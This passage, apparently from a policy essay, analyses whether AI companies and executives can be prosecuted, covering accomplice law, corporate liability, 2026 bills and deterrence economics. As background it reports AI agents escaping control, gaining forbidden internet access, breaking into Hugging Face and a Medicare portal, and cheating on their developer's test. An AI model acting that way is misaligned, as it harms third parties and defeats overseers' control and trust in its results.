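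An accomplice charge would be harder still. According to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for criminal lawyers, an accomplice must take some step to help a crime and must want it to succeed. The guide contrasts the prosecutions of Backpage and FedEx. Managers of the website Backpage edited prostitution advertisements to disguise them and coached advertisers on getting past the site's checks. Two officers pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted three more. FedEx allegedly kept delivering for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, but it gave them the same service as everyone else, and the Justice Department dropped the case four days into the trial. A company whose general-purpose chatbot helps a fraudster write emails looks more like FedEx than Backpage, unless the company tuned the chatbot for fraudsters.

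The Justice Department has shown little interest in extending these rules. Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of its criminal division, said in August 2025 that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". He was discussing cryptocurrency but added that the law was technology neutral. Mills reports that a June 2026 presidential order directed the department to prioritize cases in which someone uses AI agents to access data unlawfully. That description fits a person who deliberately uses an agent to commit a crime better than it fits a company that has lost control of its agent.

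If the escaped agents had disabled a hospital's computers and a patient had died, the vice-president would be in more legal danger. Manslaughter usually requires only recklessness or serious negligence. Even murder does not always require an intention to kill, as the California case *People v. Knoller* illustrates. Marjorie Knoller kept two huge dogs that had run out of control or threatened people and other animals about 30 times, and she ignored advice to muzzle them. After they killed a neighbour, a jury convicted her of second-degree murder, and the courts eventually upheld the conviction. The state's Supreme Court held in 2007 that the prosecution had to prove she knew she was endangering someone's life, but not that she thought death highly probable.

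OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times, which is somewhat similar to Knoller's 30 incidents, but her dogs had bitten people, whereas the known escapes mostly endangered data. According to Just Security, a developer would probably have to ignore repeated, credible warnings of a specific and serious harm before a comparable charge could succeed. Manufacturers have also fared better than dog owners under criminal law. An Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over the Pinto's fuel tank, and when a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona, prosecutors charged only the backup driver. Even so, an executive today faces more criminal risk over a single death than over a computer break-in of any size.

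### Convicting the company instead

American prosecutors can often convict a company more easily than its managers. A company is liable for crimes its employees commit on the job and at least partly for its benefit. This rule, called respondeat superior ("let the master answer"), goes back to a 1909 case in which a railway's assistant traffic manager had paid illegal rebates to favoured customers. The Supreme Court rejected the railway's argument that it could not be guilty of his crime, because a company can act only through its people. The rule can apply even when the employee broke the company's own rules.

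Under respondeat superior, a company is liable only if somebody acting for it committed the crime, so if neither the vice-president nor anyone else had the mens rea for hacking, the company isn't liable. Prosecutors might try to combine several people's knowledge, as a federal appeals court allowed against a bank in 1987. At OpenAI, they could combine what one team saw in May, when an agent got forbidden internet access, with what another team was running in July. That would show that the company knew a great deal about the danger, but not that it intended a break-in.

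England's senior-manager rule, which Parliament has recently widened, leads to the same result. The vice-president might well qualify as a senior manager acting within her authority, but the rule only makes a company liable for crimes its senior managers commit, and she has not committed one.

*Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) begins with Random Darknet Shopper, an art project that spent $100 in bitcoin each week at an online market and bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. Swiss police seized it. Prosecutors had obvious people to charge, such as whoever supplied the bitcoin or hosted the exhibition. A harder case is a program sent to buy supplies for college dormitories that starts buying drugs in a way its makers could not reasonably have foreseen. Abbott and Sarch call such cases "Hard AI Crimes" because no identifiable person is criminally to blame.

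The 2019 paper seriously considers punishing the AI itself, for example by deactivating it, and concludes that a coherent theory could support this but that the legal upheaval would outweigh the benefits. It instead recommends modest changes to the criminal law for people and more reliance on civil liability, which it considers proportionate to the problem. Its weighing of upheaval against benefits may still hold, but the problem in 2019 was a shopping program, and the paper could not have taken 1,200 agents into account.

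### Criminal investigations so far

Florida is trying the accomplice theory on OpenAI. State law treats anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime as equally guilty of it. On 21 April 2026 the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's part in the Florida State University shooting. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," he says in the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026). Uthmeier alleged that ChatGPT gave the suspect tactical advice on weapons, timing and location, and said he was considering the corporation's liability, according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026).

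In the subpoena, prosecutors requested OpenAI's policies on violent threats and on reporting crimes, as well as charts naming its executives, directors and department heads on three dates, the last being the day of the shooting. An investigator would start with such charts whether they hoped to charge an individual or only wanted to know whom to interview. OpenAI's spokeswoman, Kate Waters, responded that the company was not responsible (Fortune, 2026).

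A serious weakness of the theory is that ChatGPT is not a person and cannot be the accomplice, so the state needs a human at OpenAI who meant to help a gunman. The documents may show that an employee read the conversations beforehand and did nothing, which would be shocking but closer to FedEx's indifference than to Backpage's coaching. No charges have emerged from the investigation, but Florida followed it with a more substantial civil suit on 1 June. In September, Uthmeier used a new filing in that suit to try to stop OpenAI's development work (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*).

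In February 2026, French prosecutors searched the Paris offices of X, the social network that carries the Grok chatbot, and summoned its owner, Elon Musk, and its former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews. Their investigation covers, among other things, sexual deepfakes and Holocaust denial that Grok produced.

### Guilty without knowing

American law sometimes allows executives to be convicted of an offence they neither took part in nor knew about. Joseph Dotterweich ran a company that bought drugs from manufacturers, put its own labels on them and shipped them to customers. Some of the drugs were mislabelled or below strength. A jury convicted Dotterweich but could not agree about the company, and in 1943 the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five to four. The majority accepted that the food and drug statute could be hard on a blameless manager, but thought Congress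 had preferred to put that hardship on people who could at least find out what their business was doing, rather than on customers who could not.

John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse and wrote to him. He asked his subordinates, who told him they were dealing with it. Two months after the letter, inspectors found rodents again. Acme pleaded guilty, a jury convicted Park, and the judge fined him $250.

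In 1975, the Supreme Court upheld the conviction and set out what is now called the responsible corporate officer doctrine. The prosecution must prove that the officer's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation, or to correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so. The officer can argue in his defense that he was powerless, and if he offers evidence of this, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Delegating the work did not make Park powerless. He had already learned of a similar problem at the company's Philadelphia warehouse, so he had reason to doubt his system for cleaning warehouses worked.

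The imaginary vice-president would probably be found guilty under this rule, because she could have stopped the test by refusing to sign. Her chief executive might be too. A head of safety who objected and was overruled would have a defence. But the doctrine only determines who is guilty when a statute has already created an offence that requires no guilty mind. Offences under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act do require one, and the frontier AI laws of California and New York rely on civil penalties.

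Judges have also kept the doctrine narrow. They normally assume that a legislature meant to require a guilty mind, even when a criminal statute does not mention one. They make an exception for public welfare offences, which concern things like food, drugs and dangerous chemicals, where the public cannot protect itself and anyone in the business knows that it is closely regulated. Slabe stresses that these offences usually carry modest penalties and little stigma. A first offence under the food and drug statute, for example, carries at most a year in prison. A legislature could probably write a similar offence for AI, but if the penalty were ten years, judges would be inclined to require proof of a guilty mind, which would make convictions harder to get.

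The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act of 2023 gives managers more warning. The regulator, Ofcom, can demand information from an online service and make it name a senior manager responsible for the answer. If the company then withholds information or lies, a named manager who failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent it is also guilty. It is also an offence for a company to disobey a formal Ofcom decision about protecting children, and an officer who consented to the failure, connived at it or caused it by neglect is guilty too. The most serious of these offences carry up to two years in prison.

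An executive prosecuted under the British Act has little reason to be surprised, because the regulator has already written to the company. But this approach means the first harm goes unpunished. As Parliament passed it, the Act covered AI chatbots only in part, and it would not make the vice-president guilty for approving her test.

### The proposals of 2026

Several politicians and scholars want to close the gap. Most of their proposals would let courts convict companies, and only one or two might let prosecutors charge an executive.

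| Proposal | Who could be guilty | What must be proved | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act (US) | Companies | As introduced, that the company knew of or recklessly ignored the risk of its chatbot soliciting minors into sexual conduct, self-harm or violence | Senate committee approved it on 30 April 2026 |
| Hawley-Murphy bill (US) | Operators and developers of agents; perhaps their executives | Operator: knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. Developer: lacked reasonable safeguards, and knew or should have known the agent could hack | Announced 1 October 2026; not law |
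| Florida attorney general's plan | Companies | That the company's AI took part in a crime or helped someone commit one | Announced September 2026; not law |
| Australian offence | Companies; perhaps individuals | Harmful conduct by a model, and a failure to take reasonable steps against it | Under consideration since November 2026 |
| Darryl Slabe's offence | Companies | Serious harm by the company's AI; the company must then prove it took reasonable precautions | A researcher's proposal, August 2026 |
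| Mihailis Diamantis's plan | Companies | A crime by an AI that the company controlled and benefited from | A scholar's proposal |

The Hawley-Murphy bill, officially the AI Agent Accountability Act, would change the result for the vice-president's company, and possibly for her. The fullest account of it is in Chinese, in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* by 葉 (2026). The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act so that a developer could be guilty without intending a break-in. A company that tests whether a model can attack software plainly knows that the model might be able to, so the trial would be about the company's safeguards. In OpenAI's case, the obvious place to begin would be the monitoring it did not run.

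Mills describes an odder test for operators, under which the operator must knowingly run an agent that "recklessly" causes damage. People are reckless when they see a risk and take it anyway, and a court would have to decide what recklessness means for software.

葉 reports that Murphy said executives could face jail if their products do damage. But the bill's main categories are operators and developers, which will usually be companies. To imprison the vice-president, prosecutors would have to persuade a court that she was a developer or operator, or had helped her company commit the offence. The bill would also let state attorneys general prosecute, so dozens of prosecutors could bring a case against her.

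The GUARD Act is further along but would threaten companies with much smaller penalties. The Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's office. The version Hawley introduced in October 2025 set a maximum fine of $100,000 for each offence, about one minute of OpenAI's current revenue. A conviction would matter to a company that size only if it covered a great many offences, or if customers and investors cared about it.

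Reports of Florida's plan describe two different crimes. *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (Espy, 2026) refers to chatbots that "engage in crimes", while *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* (FOX 35 Orlando, 2026) refers to AI products that people use to facilitate crimes. The second would cover far more, since people can use a general-purpose chatbot to facilitate almost any crime, for example by asking it for directions. Unless the final text required some fault by the company, a developer could avoid guilt only by making its product much less useful.

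Australia and Slabe would both use a failure-to-prevent offence, which Britain developed for bribery, tax evasion and fraud. In the fraud version, prosecutors must show that someone associated with a large organisation committed fraud intending to benefit it. The organisation is then guilty unless it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. The existing offence does not cover AI agents because they are not "persons associated" with an organisation. Slabe would replace the associated person with an AI system, and the underlying crime with harm above a threshold set by statute, so prosecutors would not have to show that the agents' conduct met the definition of hacking or fraud.

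Two parts of Slabe's proposal fit July's incident well. His definition of deployment includes a company's internal use, so an unreleased research model would count. The company also has to prove that its precautions were reasonable, which makes sense when nearly all the evidence is on its own servers. But if Congress set the harm threshold anywhere near the level in the state reporting laws, the break-in at Hugging Face would fall far below it, and the offence would not cover the incident that prompted it. Slabe expects few convictions and thinks the main benefit would be a change in how companies treat risk.

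Australia's government became interested in criminal liability for AI companies after OpenAI's agents hacked a Medicare statistics portal in September. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded", according to Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*. Ministers are also considering criminal penalties for serious breaches of new safety standards, even if nobody is hurt.

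It is unclear whether the Australian offence would cover executives. Ministers have talked about companies, but Avinash Singh, a criminal lawyer, expects that "a company or individual" could be responsible (Taylor, 2026, *Humans or robots?*). Singh also describes the gap in the law as harm that AI causes without human intent or negligence. A failure-to-prevent offence would not fill that gap entirely, because a company that had taken every reasonable step would still be innocent. It would, however, make ordinary carelessness criminal and easier to prove.

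Diamantis, a law professor, would keep respondeat superior and treat the AI as an employee. If a company controls an AI and benefits from what it does, the AI's conduct would count as the company's. All existing corporate criminal law would apply, without a new offence. Slabe objects that the company's safeguards would then be irrelevant to its guilt, as they are when a human employee commits a crime. He also doubts that prosecutors could easily prove a mental state, which Diamantis would infer from a pattern of harmful conduct.

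July's incident raises a further problem for the plan. A company is liable for an employee's crime only if the employee meant at least partly to benefit the company, but the agents were cheating on OpenAI's own test. If an employee falsified results to fool his employer, a court might well consider the employer a victim.

### Should executives face prosecution?

Giorgos Tsetis, who co-founded the hair-growth supplement company Nutrafol and has since invested in Anthropic and xAI, makes one of the stronger arguments for personal accountability. Tsetis (2026) argues in *no one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* that executives can make billions from a gamble with public safety while the company pays for any loss, and that fines become a business expense. He recalls lying awake over the safety of his supplements because the law made him personally responsible, presumably under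 the same statute used to prosecute Park.

He thinks the worry improved his decisions. He had a checklist of what to test, but personal exposure also made him think about what the checklist was missing and ensured that he heard bad news early. This is one man's memory of a business that did well, and a hair supplement is much easier to understand than a frontier model. But the mechanism is plausible, and it would affect decisions that regulators haven't thought to write rules about.

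Tsetis would punish only executives who release a system they know poses serious risks, deny their safety teams resources or ignore them, or hide problems from regulators and the public. He leaves open whether the penalties should be civil or criminal. The vice-president who read the memo and signed would be a borderline case, because she knowingly took a risk but was running a test, not releasing a product.

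Fairness is another argument for prosecuting executives. Arizona prosecutors charged only the backup driver over the Uber crash. She had been watching a video on her phone, was at fault, and pleaded guilty. The executives who had decided how to test the cars and how many people to put in them faced no charges. When prosecutors look for a person close to the harm, they tend to charge someone with little power and a modest salary.

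Opponents can reply that juries judge with hindsight. In a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, only 24% of people deciding in advance whether a city should pay for a flood precaution thought the risk justified the cost. Among those told that the city had gone without it and a flood had followed, 57% thought the city had been negligent. AI companies are especially vulnerable to this, because their safety reports list so many possible disasters that almost any real one will seem to have been predicted. The objection is strongest against offences based on negligence or on Park's rule. It is weaker where the prosecution must prove what the defendant knew at the time, although hindsight can also affect how a jury reads an old email.

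Blame may also fall on whoever signed off on a model's release, even though dozens of people contribute to it. A law that punishes the signatory gives a company a reason to choose someone expendable. Conscientious people might also turn the job down, which would work against the law's purpose. The Park rule handles this better because it bases liability on authority rather than signatures, and Park had signed nothing about rodents. Courts would still have to determine who had the power to stop a training run, and the chief executive, the board and the head of research might each point to the others.

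Selective prosecution is a more serious worry in AI than in the grocery business. Last summer's incidents extended beyond OpenAI. Anthropic reviewed its own tests and disclosed three intrusions that it had not previously noticed, and Meta made a similar disclosure. Under a broad new offence, prosecutors could have investigated executives at any of the three companies, and they would have had to choose among them. Most state attorneys general are elected, and trying a famous chief executive would help a campaign. A government that disliked a company's politics, or wanted a favour from it, could also threaten its executives with prosecution. Requiring proof of a guilty mind reduces the number of people a prosecutor can threaten, and so does requiring a regulator's order first.

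The best objection to prosecuting managers is that it would encourage concealment. Anthropic searched its old records voluntarily. If finding an intrusion could send a manager to prison, her lawyer would tell her not to look, and her colleagues would say little to investigators until they had their own lawyers. Outside researchers learned a good deal from the agents' records at OpenAI because the company gave them access. Civil suits already discourage such openness, but a manager has more reason to keep quiet if she could go to prison than if her employer might have to pay damages.

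Legislators could meet much of this objection by making concealment itself the crime and treating prompt disclosure as a defence, or at least as a reason for leniency. Lying to a federal agency is already punishable by up to five years in prison, and in 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, over his cover-up of a data breach. But a company with no duty to report an incident can often stay silent without lying, so a concealment offence would work only alongside a broader duty to report.

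Ed Santow, a professor at the University of Technology Sydney, would give criminal law a small role. He told Dynamic Business that civil penalties would be "much more useful", and pointed to workplace safety law, where unreasonable conduct brings a civil penalty and reckless disregard for safety can bring criminal charges. Under that approach, the vice-president's company would face a civil penalty for a poorly designed test. She would be prosecuted only if the memo had made the danger to other people clear and she had signed anyway.

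## In theory, which threat should change decisions more?

Economists usually treat liability as a price. A company that expects to pay for harm will spend money on preventing it, as long as prevention costs less than the payments it avoids. In the simplest model, the company takes a precaution if:

*cost of the precaution < fall in the probability of harm × size of the harm × share of the harm the company expects to pay*

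The share of losses a company expects to pay depends on whether victims sue, whether they win, and how much of their loss a court awards. If victims sue, have an even chance of winning, and would recover 80% of their losses, the company expects to pay 40%.

This example uses invented numbers. An AI company has a new model ready for release. The release would earn $400 million and has a 2% chance of causing $5 billion in harm, so the expected harm is $100 million. Extra testing would cost $20 million and halve the chance to 1%, preventing $50 million of expected harm, so society should want the company to do it. If the company expects to pay for 40% of any harm, the testing saves it $20 million on average, which just covers its cost. If the company expects to pay for only 30%, the testing saves it $15 million, and it won't do the testing.

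Liability would not stop this release. Even a company that paid for all the harm would keep $330 million after paying for testing and expected damages. Courts would have to charge it more than $38 billion for $5 billion of harm before it would cancel the release. If these numbers are correct, this is the right result, because the release does more good than harm.

### Care and activity

The company in this example faces strict liability. Under negligence, a careful company pays nothing, so testing would save the company its whole share of the $100 million in expected harm. It would then test even if it expected to pay only 20% of that harm. This assumes that a court counts the testing as part of reasonable care and makes a careless company pay even for harm the testing would not have prevented.

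The weakness of negligence is that a careful company ignores the remaining risk. Suppose the company has a smaller model that would earn $30 million after the same testing and leave $50 million of expected harm. It would release the model under negligence and keep the $30 million, but hold it back under strict liability with full payment because it would lose $20 million. Society is better off without the smaller model unless customers gain at least $20 million more from it than they pay.

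Economists use the term "activity level" for how much of a risky activity someone does. Arlen and Kraakman argue in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997) that only strict liability makes a company consider the full social cost when deciding whether to produce something and how much. A court could in theory find a release itself careless, but negligence cases usually concern how a company did something, not how often. Negligence liability should therefore mostly affect the direction of AI progress, while strict liability could also affect its pace.

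Customers can sometimes make a company careful without either rule. *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2010) starts from an idealised model in which buyers know how risky a product is and pay less for a dangerous one. The maker then takes the right precautions without any liability, and lawsuits only add legal costs. But customers cannot easily see how well an AI company tests its models, and nobody had bought the research model that broke into Hugging Face. The case for liability is strongest when the victims are not customers, because they never had a chance to refuse the product.

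### Why punish managers too?

A company that pays for all the harm it causes has good reason to discipline careless managers itself. Polinsky and Shavell (1993) argue in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment* that the state may have reason to punish them as well, because an employer's punishments may be too weak.

In their example, an accident would cause $500,000 of harm and has a 4% chance of happening if a worker is careless, or 1% if he takes care, which costs him $2,000 in effort. He will take the job only if he expects to end up with at least $30,000, and the worst his employer can do after an accident is withhold his pay. To attract a careful worker, the employer must offer $32,323, which the worker loses if there is an accident. But at that wage he ends up with $31,030 on average if he is careless and $30,000 if he is careful, so he chooses to be careless. Counting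 expected damages, a year of his work costs the company $50,000.

Now suppose the state also fines the employee $100,000 after an accident. His wage rises to $33,333 to cover this risk. He now keeps an average of $30,000 if he takes care and $28,000 if he doesn't, so he takes care. His work costs the company $38,000, or $37,000 if the court subtracts his fine from the company's damages, so the company gains from a law that punishes its own staff.

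The state can collect more from an employee than an employer can because it can jail people who don't pay, which encourages them to borrow from relatives. When that is not enough, Polinsky and Shavell would consider prison, provided the burden on society is small enough. Segerson and Tietenberg (1992) likewise describe prison as a possible second-best option when a person's assets are too small for a fine to work. Polinsky and Shavell would punish employees only for negligence but keep the company strictly liable. Careful employees would then not be liable, and if courts made no mistakes, the threat of prison would work without anyone being jailed.

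They also reject the alternative of charging the company more than the harm it caused, because a company that already pays for all the harm it causes is doing what it can to control its staff, and extra damages would mainly raise its prices. They make an exception for companies that often escape liability. If victims of our AI company win only 40% of their lawsuits, a court could multiply their damages by 2.5 so that the company would expect to pay for all the harm. Legislators who worry that AI companies pay too little could therefore raise damages without prosecuting anyone.

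This theory fits an AI company imperfectly. In the 1993 model, the company wants its staff to be careful, but some are not. At an AI company, the person taking the risk may be a founder who controls the board, and the board is unlikely to cut his pay for it. Polinsky and Shavell also assumed that few top managers were worth several million dollars. Some AI founders are worth billions, so a fine could affect them more, though the worst accidents would still cost more than they own.

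*Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (Kraakman 1998), a survey of this research, describes other situations in which company liability fails. The company may be unable to pay, a problem that insurance only partly solves. Or managers who expect the company to go bankrupt may take risks to save their jobs. An AI start-up with six months of money left could be in that position, because its managers have little reason to worry about a lawsuit three years from now if the company may not exist by then.

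But Kraakman also gives reasons to start with the company. An outsider often cannot tell which of many employees caused the harm, while the company may be able to find out. Even if it can't, it can improve its training and procedures. He also cites the law professor Bruce Chapman's argument that company liability protects against overcompliance, in which managers spend too much of the company's money to avoid personal blame.

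### What the executive would do

To compare the two threats, suppose the AI company pays nothing for harm, but the executive who approves releases can be imprisoned for it. She receives 1% of the profit and would give up $500 million to avoid prison. For now, assume that her chance of conviction after harm is the same whether or not she approved the extra testing, as it might be under a rule like the one in Park's case.

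The testing costs her 1% of $20 million, or $200,000. It lowers the chance of harm by one percentage point, which is worth her chance of conviction after harm times $5 million. The benefit equals the cost when that chance is 4%, so she approves the testing if conviction is at least that likely.

She is much less willing to abandon the release. Her share of the profit after the testing is $3.8 million, and the remaining 1% chance of harm costs her $5 million multiplied by her chance of conviction. She therefore gains by abandoning the release only if conviction is more than 76% likely.

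The company's 40% and the executive's 4% measure different things. Reaching 40% requires victims to recover a large part of their losses, while reaching 4% requires one conviction for every 25 disasters. For a break-in like July's, the chance of conviction in the United States is now probably close to zero, so the executive would ignore the threat. But a new law could change her mind about testing without producing many convictions.

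The table changes one assumption at a time. "Never" means that even a 100% share, or a 100% chance of conviction, would not be enough.

| Change to the example | Company tests if it expects to pay at least | Company abandons the release above | Executive tests if conviction after harm is at least | Executive abandons the release above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | Never | 4% | 76% |
| Harm is $50 billion | 4% | 76% | 4% | 76% |
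| Chance of harm is 20%, or 10% with testing | 4% | 76% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Testing costs $100 million | Never | Never | 20% | 60% |
| Executive values avoiding prison at $100 million | 40% | Never | 20% | Never |
| Executive receives 0.4% of profit | 40% | Never | 1.6% | 30% |
| Executive receives 10% of profit | 40% | Never | 40% | Never |

The personal threat is powerful mainly because the executive bears all of her prison sentence but only 1% of the cost of testing. The same imbalance can make her too cautious. Suppose testing costs $100 million, perhaps because it delays the release, and that this is twice the harm it prevents. The company refuses the testing even when it has to pay for all the harm, but the executive approves it if she has a 20% chance of conviction. Personal liability could therefore slow AI when the delay is not worth it.

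The size of a disaster also affects the two threats differently. When the harm grows from $5 billion to $50 billion, the company has ten times as much reason to test, assuming it could pay. The executive has no more reason than before unless the larger disaster brings a longer sentence or more determined prosecutors, and a sentence cannot keep growing with the harm. This seriously limits the threat of prosecution if the main worry about AI is a very large and unlikely disaster.

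The threat of prison should deter an executive more easily when their share of the profit is small. *Monetary Liability for Breach of the Duty of Care?* (Spamann, 2015) cites an estimate that the median American chief executive effectively owns about 0.4% of the company. A founder with 10% should be harder to deter, because they bear a tenth of the cost of any precaution and give up far more by cancelling a release. But founders might also value avoiding prison more, since they have more money to enjoy outside it. Nobody has measured that value for AI executives, so the $500 million is the weakest number in the example.

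The results change again if courts convict only careless executives and never make mistakes. Testing then removes all of the executive's risk of prison instead of half. She approves the testing at a 2% chance of conviction and never abandons the release, since a careful release can't send her to prison. Polinsky and Shavell recommend this version, in which society gets the testing and keeps the product.

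### What shareholders can undo

A company can try to offset a threat against its executives by changing how it pays them. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025), in *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement*, study companies that find harmful conduct profitable even after penalties. In their main example, a company earns 5 units of profit and its manager owns 0.4% of it. A fixed fine of 0.25 on the company changes nothing, because the company treats it as a cost of doing business. A fine of 0.04 on the manager, twice her pay, is much harder to offset. Shareholders would have to raise her stake to almost 9.3%, which would cost them about 0.44, to restore her incentive to pursue the harmful activity.

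But they can promise to pay her fine, which costs them only 0.04. Such promises are common for civil liability, and they turn a fine on a manager into a small fine on the company. The company cannot serve a prison sentence for her, though it can raise her pay to make the risk acceptable. Admati and colleagues accept that prison could deter strongly but note that prosecutors have often been reluctant to charge executives and have often lost when they did.

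Their reasoning implies that a threat of prison cannot easily stop a very profitable release. If conviction after harm were 80% likely, our AI executive would abandon the release, because even after testing, her risk of prison costs her $4 million and her share of the profit is only $3.8 million. But the company could raise her pay by slightly more than $200,000 and get its $380 million release.

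It is harder for the company to pay the executive to skip the testing. Suppose conviction is 50% likely. The testing then reduces her expected cost of prison by $2.5 million, so she would skip it only if her share of the profit rose above 12.5%. The company would have to pay her about $46 million more to save $20 million. It could instead offer her a smaller bonus for skipping the tests, but it would have to put that offer in writing or count on her to trust an illegal promise. With these numbers, the threat of prison is better at getting safeguards approved than at stopping releases.

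Penalties on companies can backfire when they are too low. In one of Admati and colleagues' examples, a company pays a fine based on the total harm it causes and can make its activity 20% less harmful. Doing so lowers the fine per unit of activity, so the company does more of it, and total harm rises by about a quarter. An AI company that made each agent somewhat safer and then ran many more of them could also increase total harm.

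### When looking for problems is expensive

Most of the models so far assume that someone notices the harm. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, identified a problem that arises when harm is hard to detect. As Kraakman explains it, a company that monitors its staff prevents some crimes but also makes the authorities more likely to learn of the rest. If the second effect is larger, the company is better off not monitoring.

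This could happen at an AI company. In a made-up example, the company's agents have a 10% chance each year of getting out and causing $100 million of harm. Monitoring lowers that chance to 8% but doubles the chance that the authorities find out, from 30% to 60%. If the penalty equals the harm, the company expects to pay $3 million a year without monitoring and $4.8 million with it. A higher penalty widens this gap if it is the same in both cases. Hamdani and Klement reach a related conclusion, that harsh penalties on professional firms can discourage monitoring.

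Employees also have reason to doubt a company's promise to investigate, because an investigation could hurt the company. Arlen and Kraakman therefore recommend a large penalty with a discount for companies that police themselves. The discounted penalty should equal the harm divided by the chance of detection. In the example, a company that monitors would pay about $167 million when caught, and one that doesn't might pay $500 million. Their expected payments would be $8 million and $15 million a year, so monitoring would save $7 million a year. Both companies are still strictly liable, so both also have a reason to limit how many risky agents they run.

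Admati and colleagues are more suspicious of discounts. Since May 2025, the Justice Department has promised not to charge companies that report their own wrongdoing, cooperate fully and put things right. If the remaining penalties are lower than the profits from the wrongdoing, such a policy makes it more profitable, and companies may do more of it before they confess. Arlen and Kraakman's proposal largely avoids this problem because their discounted penalty is still large, but a discount that removes nearly all of the penalty would not avoid it.

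Scholars also disagree about whether companies need criminal liability at all. Kraakman's survey finds a weak case for separating criminal from civil liability, since a civil penalty could be just as large. Arlen (2012), in *Corporate Criminal Liability*, argues that optimal deterrence of corporate crime generally requires criminal liability for both the company and the individuals. Buell (2017), in *Criminally Bad Management*, explains that people so often turn to criminal law for managers because civil suits and pay arrangements have only limited effects on them.

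### Launch dates and safety research

The company in the worked example had already built its model. Liability can matter more before the company has spent that money. If training the model would cost $350 million, a company that expected to pay for more than 60% of the harm would not train it, although it would still release a model it already had.

Dawid and Muehlheusser (2020) model this earlier stage for self-driving cars in *Smart Products*. In their model, a single company decides how much to invest in safety, when to launch and what price to charge. It pays a fixed share of the damage from accidents, and its customers bear the rest. The model uses figures from the American car market, including accident rates, car prices and the average damage in a crash.

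Making the company pay a higher share of the damage delays the cars' launch and makes them less safe at first, but safer in the long run. The company earns a return on safety research by selling cars, so the research is worth less when liability delays the launch and reduces early sales. For about the first eight years, the company with no liability has the safest technology. The company with the heaviest liability takes about 20 years to become the safest. If the company has to pay more than 29% of the damage, it never develops the car.

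The 29% is not a forecast for AI, or even for cars. Dawid and Muehlheusser chose the cost of safety research so that some cutoff would exist. In their model, a company with no liability still invests in safety because its customers fear accidents and will pay more for a safer car. That incentive is much weaker for an AI product that mostly endangers people other than its customers. The delay is a more general result, because any cost that rises with sales makes an early launch less attractive.

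A negligence rule avoids much of the delay in this model. The company invests earlier because it escapes liability once its cars reach the required standard, and their long-run safety doesn't suffer. A minimum safety standard for launch has nearly the same effect. Both work only if someone can set the standard, which is harder for a general-purpose AI model than for a car.

Liability can also encourage research. The economists Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore published a model in which a company chooses how safe and how novel to make its product. According to *Product Liability, Multidimensional R&D and Innovation* (Lin and Zhang, 2019), higher liability in that model increases research on safety and does not affect novelty, provided that work on one does not affect the cost of the other.

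Lin and Zhang's own model adds customers' reactions. A safer product sells better, which makes novelty more profitable, so higher liability can increase both safety and novelty. But if safety research makes novelty more expensive, higher liability can reduce novelty. Either effect could occur at an AI company. Staff and computers used to test one model can't be used to train the next, but a method that stops a model from ignoring instructions also makes it more useful. Liability should slow progress less when safety work also improves the product.

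*Product Safety* (Daughety and Reinganum, 1992) models research as repeated attempts with uncertain results. The company develops a design, finds out how safe it is, and then either sells it or pays to try again. If liability is high compared with the extra cost of making a safe product, the company keeps trying until a design is safe enough. That takes four attempts on average if one design in four is safe enough, and ten if only one in ten is. The model leaves out how long each attempt takes, but if attempts take time, stricter liability would delay the launch.

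When liability is low, the company may use research to find a cheaper and more dangerous design. This unusual prediction depends on safe products costing more to make. The prediction seems plausible for AI when a safeguard, such as a second model that checks every answer, costs money each time someone uses the product.

### What the models leave out

Courts' mistakes affect the two threats differently. A company that wrongly loses a lawsuit can spread the cost over many shareholders and products, but a wrongly convicted executive can't share a prison sentence. If juries sometimes convict careful executives, executives will take excessive precautions. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that legal errors weaken their argument for punishing employees. Spamann similarly argues that if courts held managers personally liable for the full cost of bad business decisions, even careful managers might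 refuse to serve or demand much higher pay. He thinks making them pay a small part of the loss would be more promising if lawsuits were less expensive.

The models also assume that people estimate risks correctly. If our AI company believes that the chance of harm is below 0.8% when it is really 2%, it will skip the testing even if it expects to pay for all the harm. The threat of prosecution still works at lower estimates. If the executive is certain that harm would lead to her conviction, she will approve the testing unless she believes the chance of harm is below 0.08%. But an executive who is sure that her model is harmless will ignore both threats, and people who run AI companies may be unusually confident in their own products.

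Most of these models contain only one company. Lin and Zhang extend theirs to several and find that both novelty and safety fall as the number of companies rises, because each sells less. They also cite a 2013 model by Florian Baumann and Klaus Heine in which competition makes companies launch new products too early. In the worked example, a short delay for testing could lose the company $100 million in sales to a rival, and no amount of ordinary liability would then persuade it to wait. If the law made every competitor do the same testing, each would lose fewer sales by waiting, so such a rule might achieve more than a larger threat against one company.

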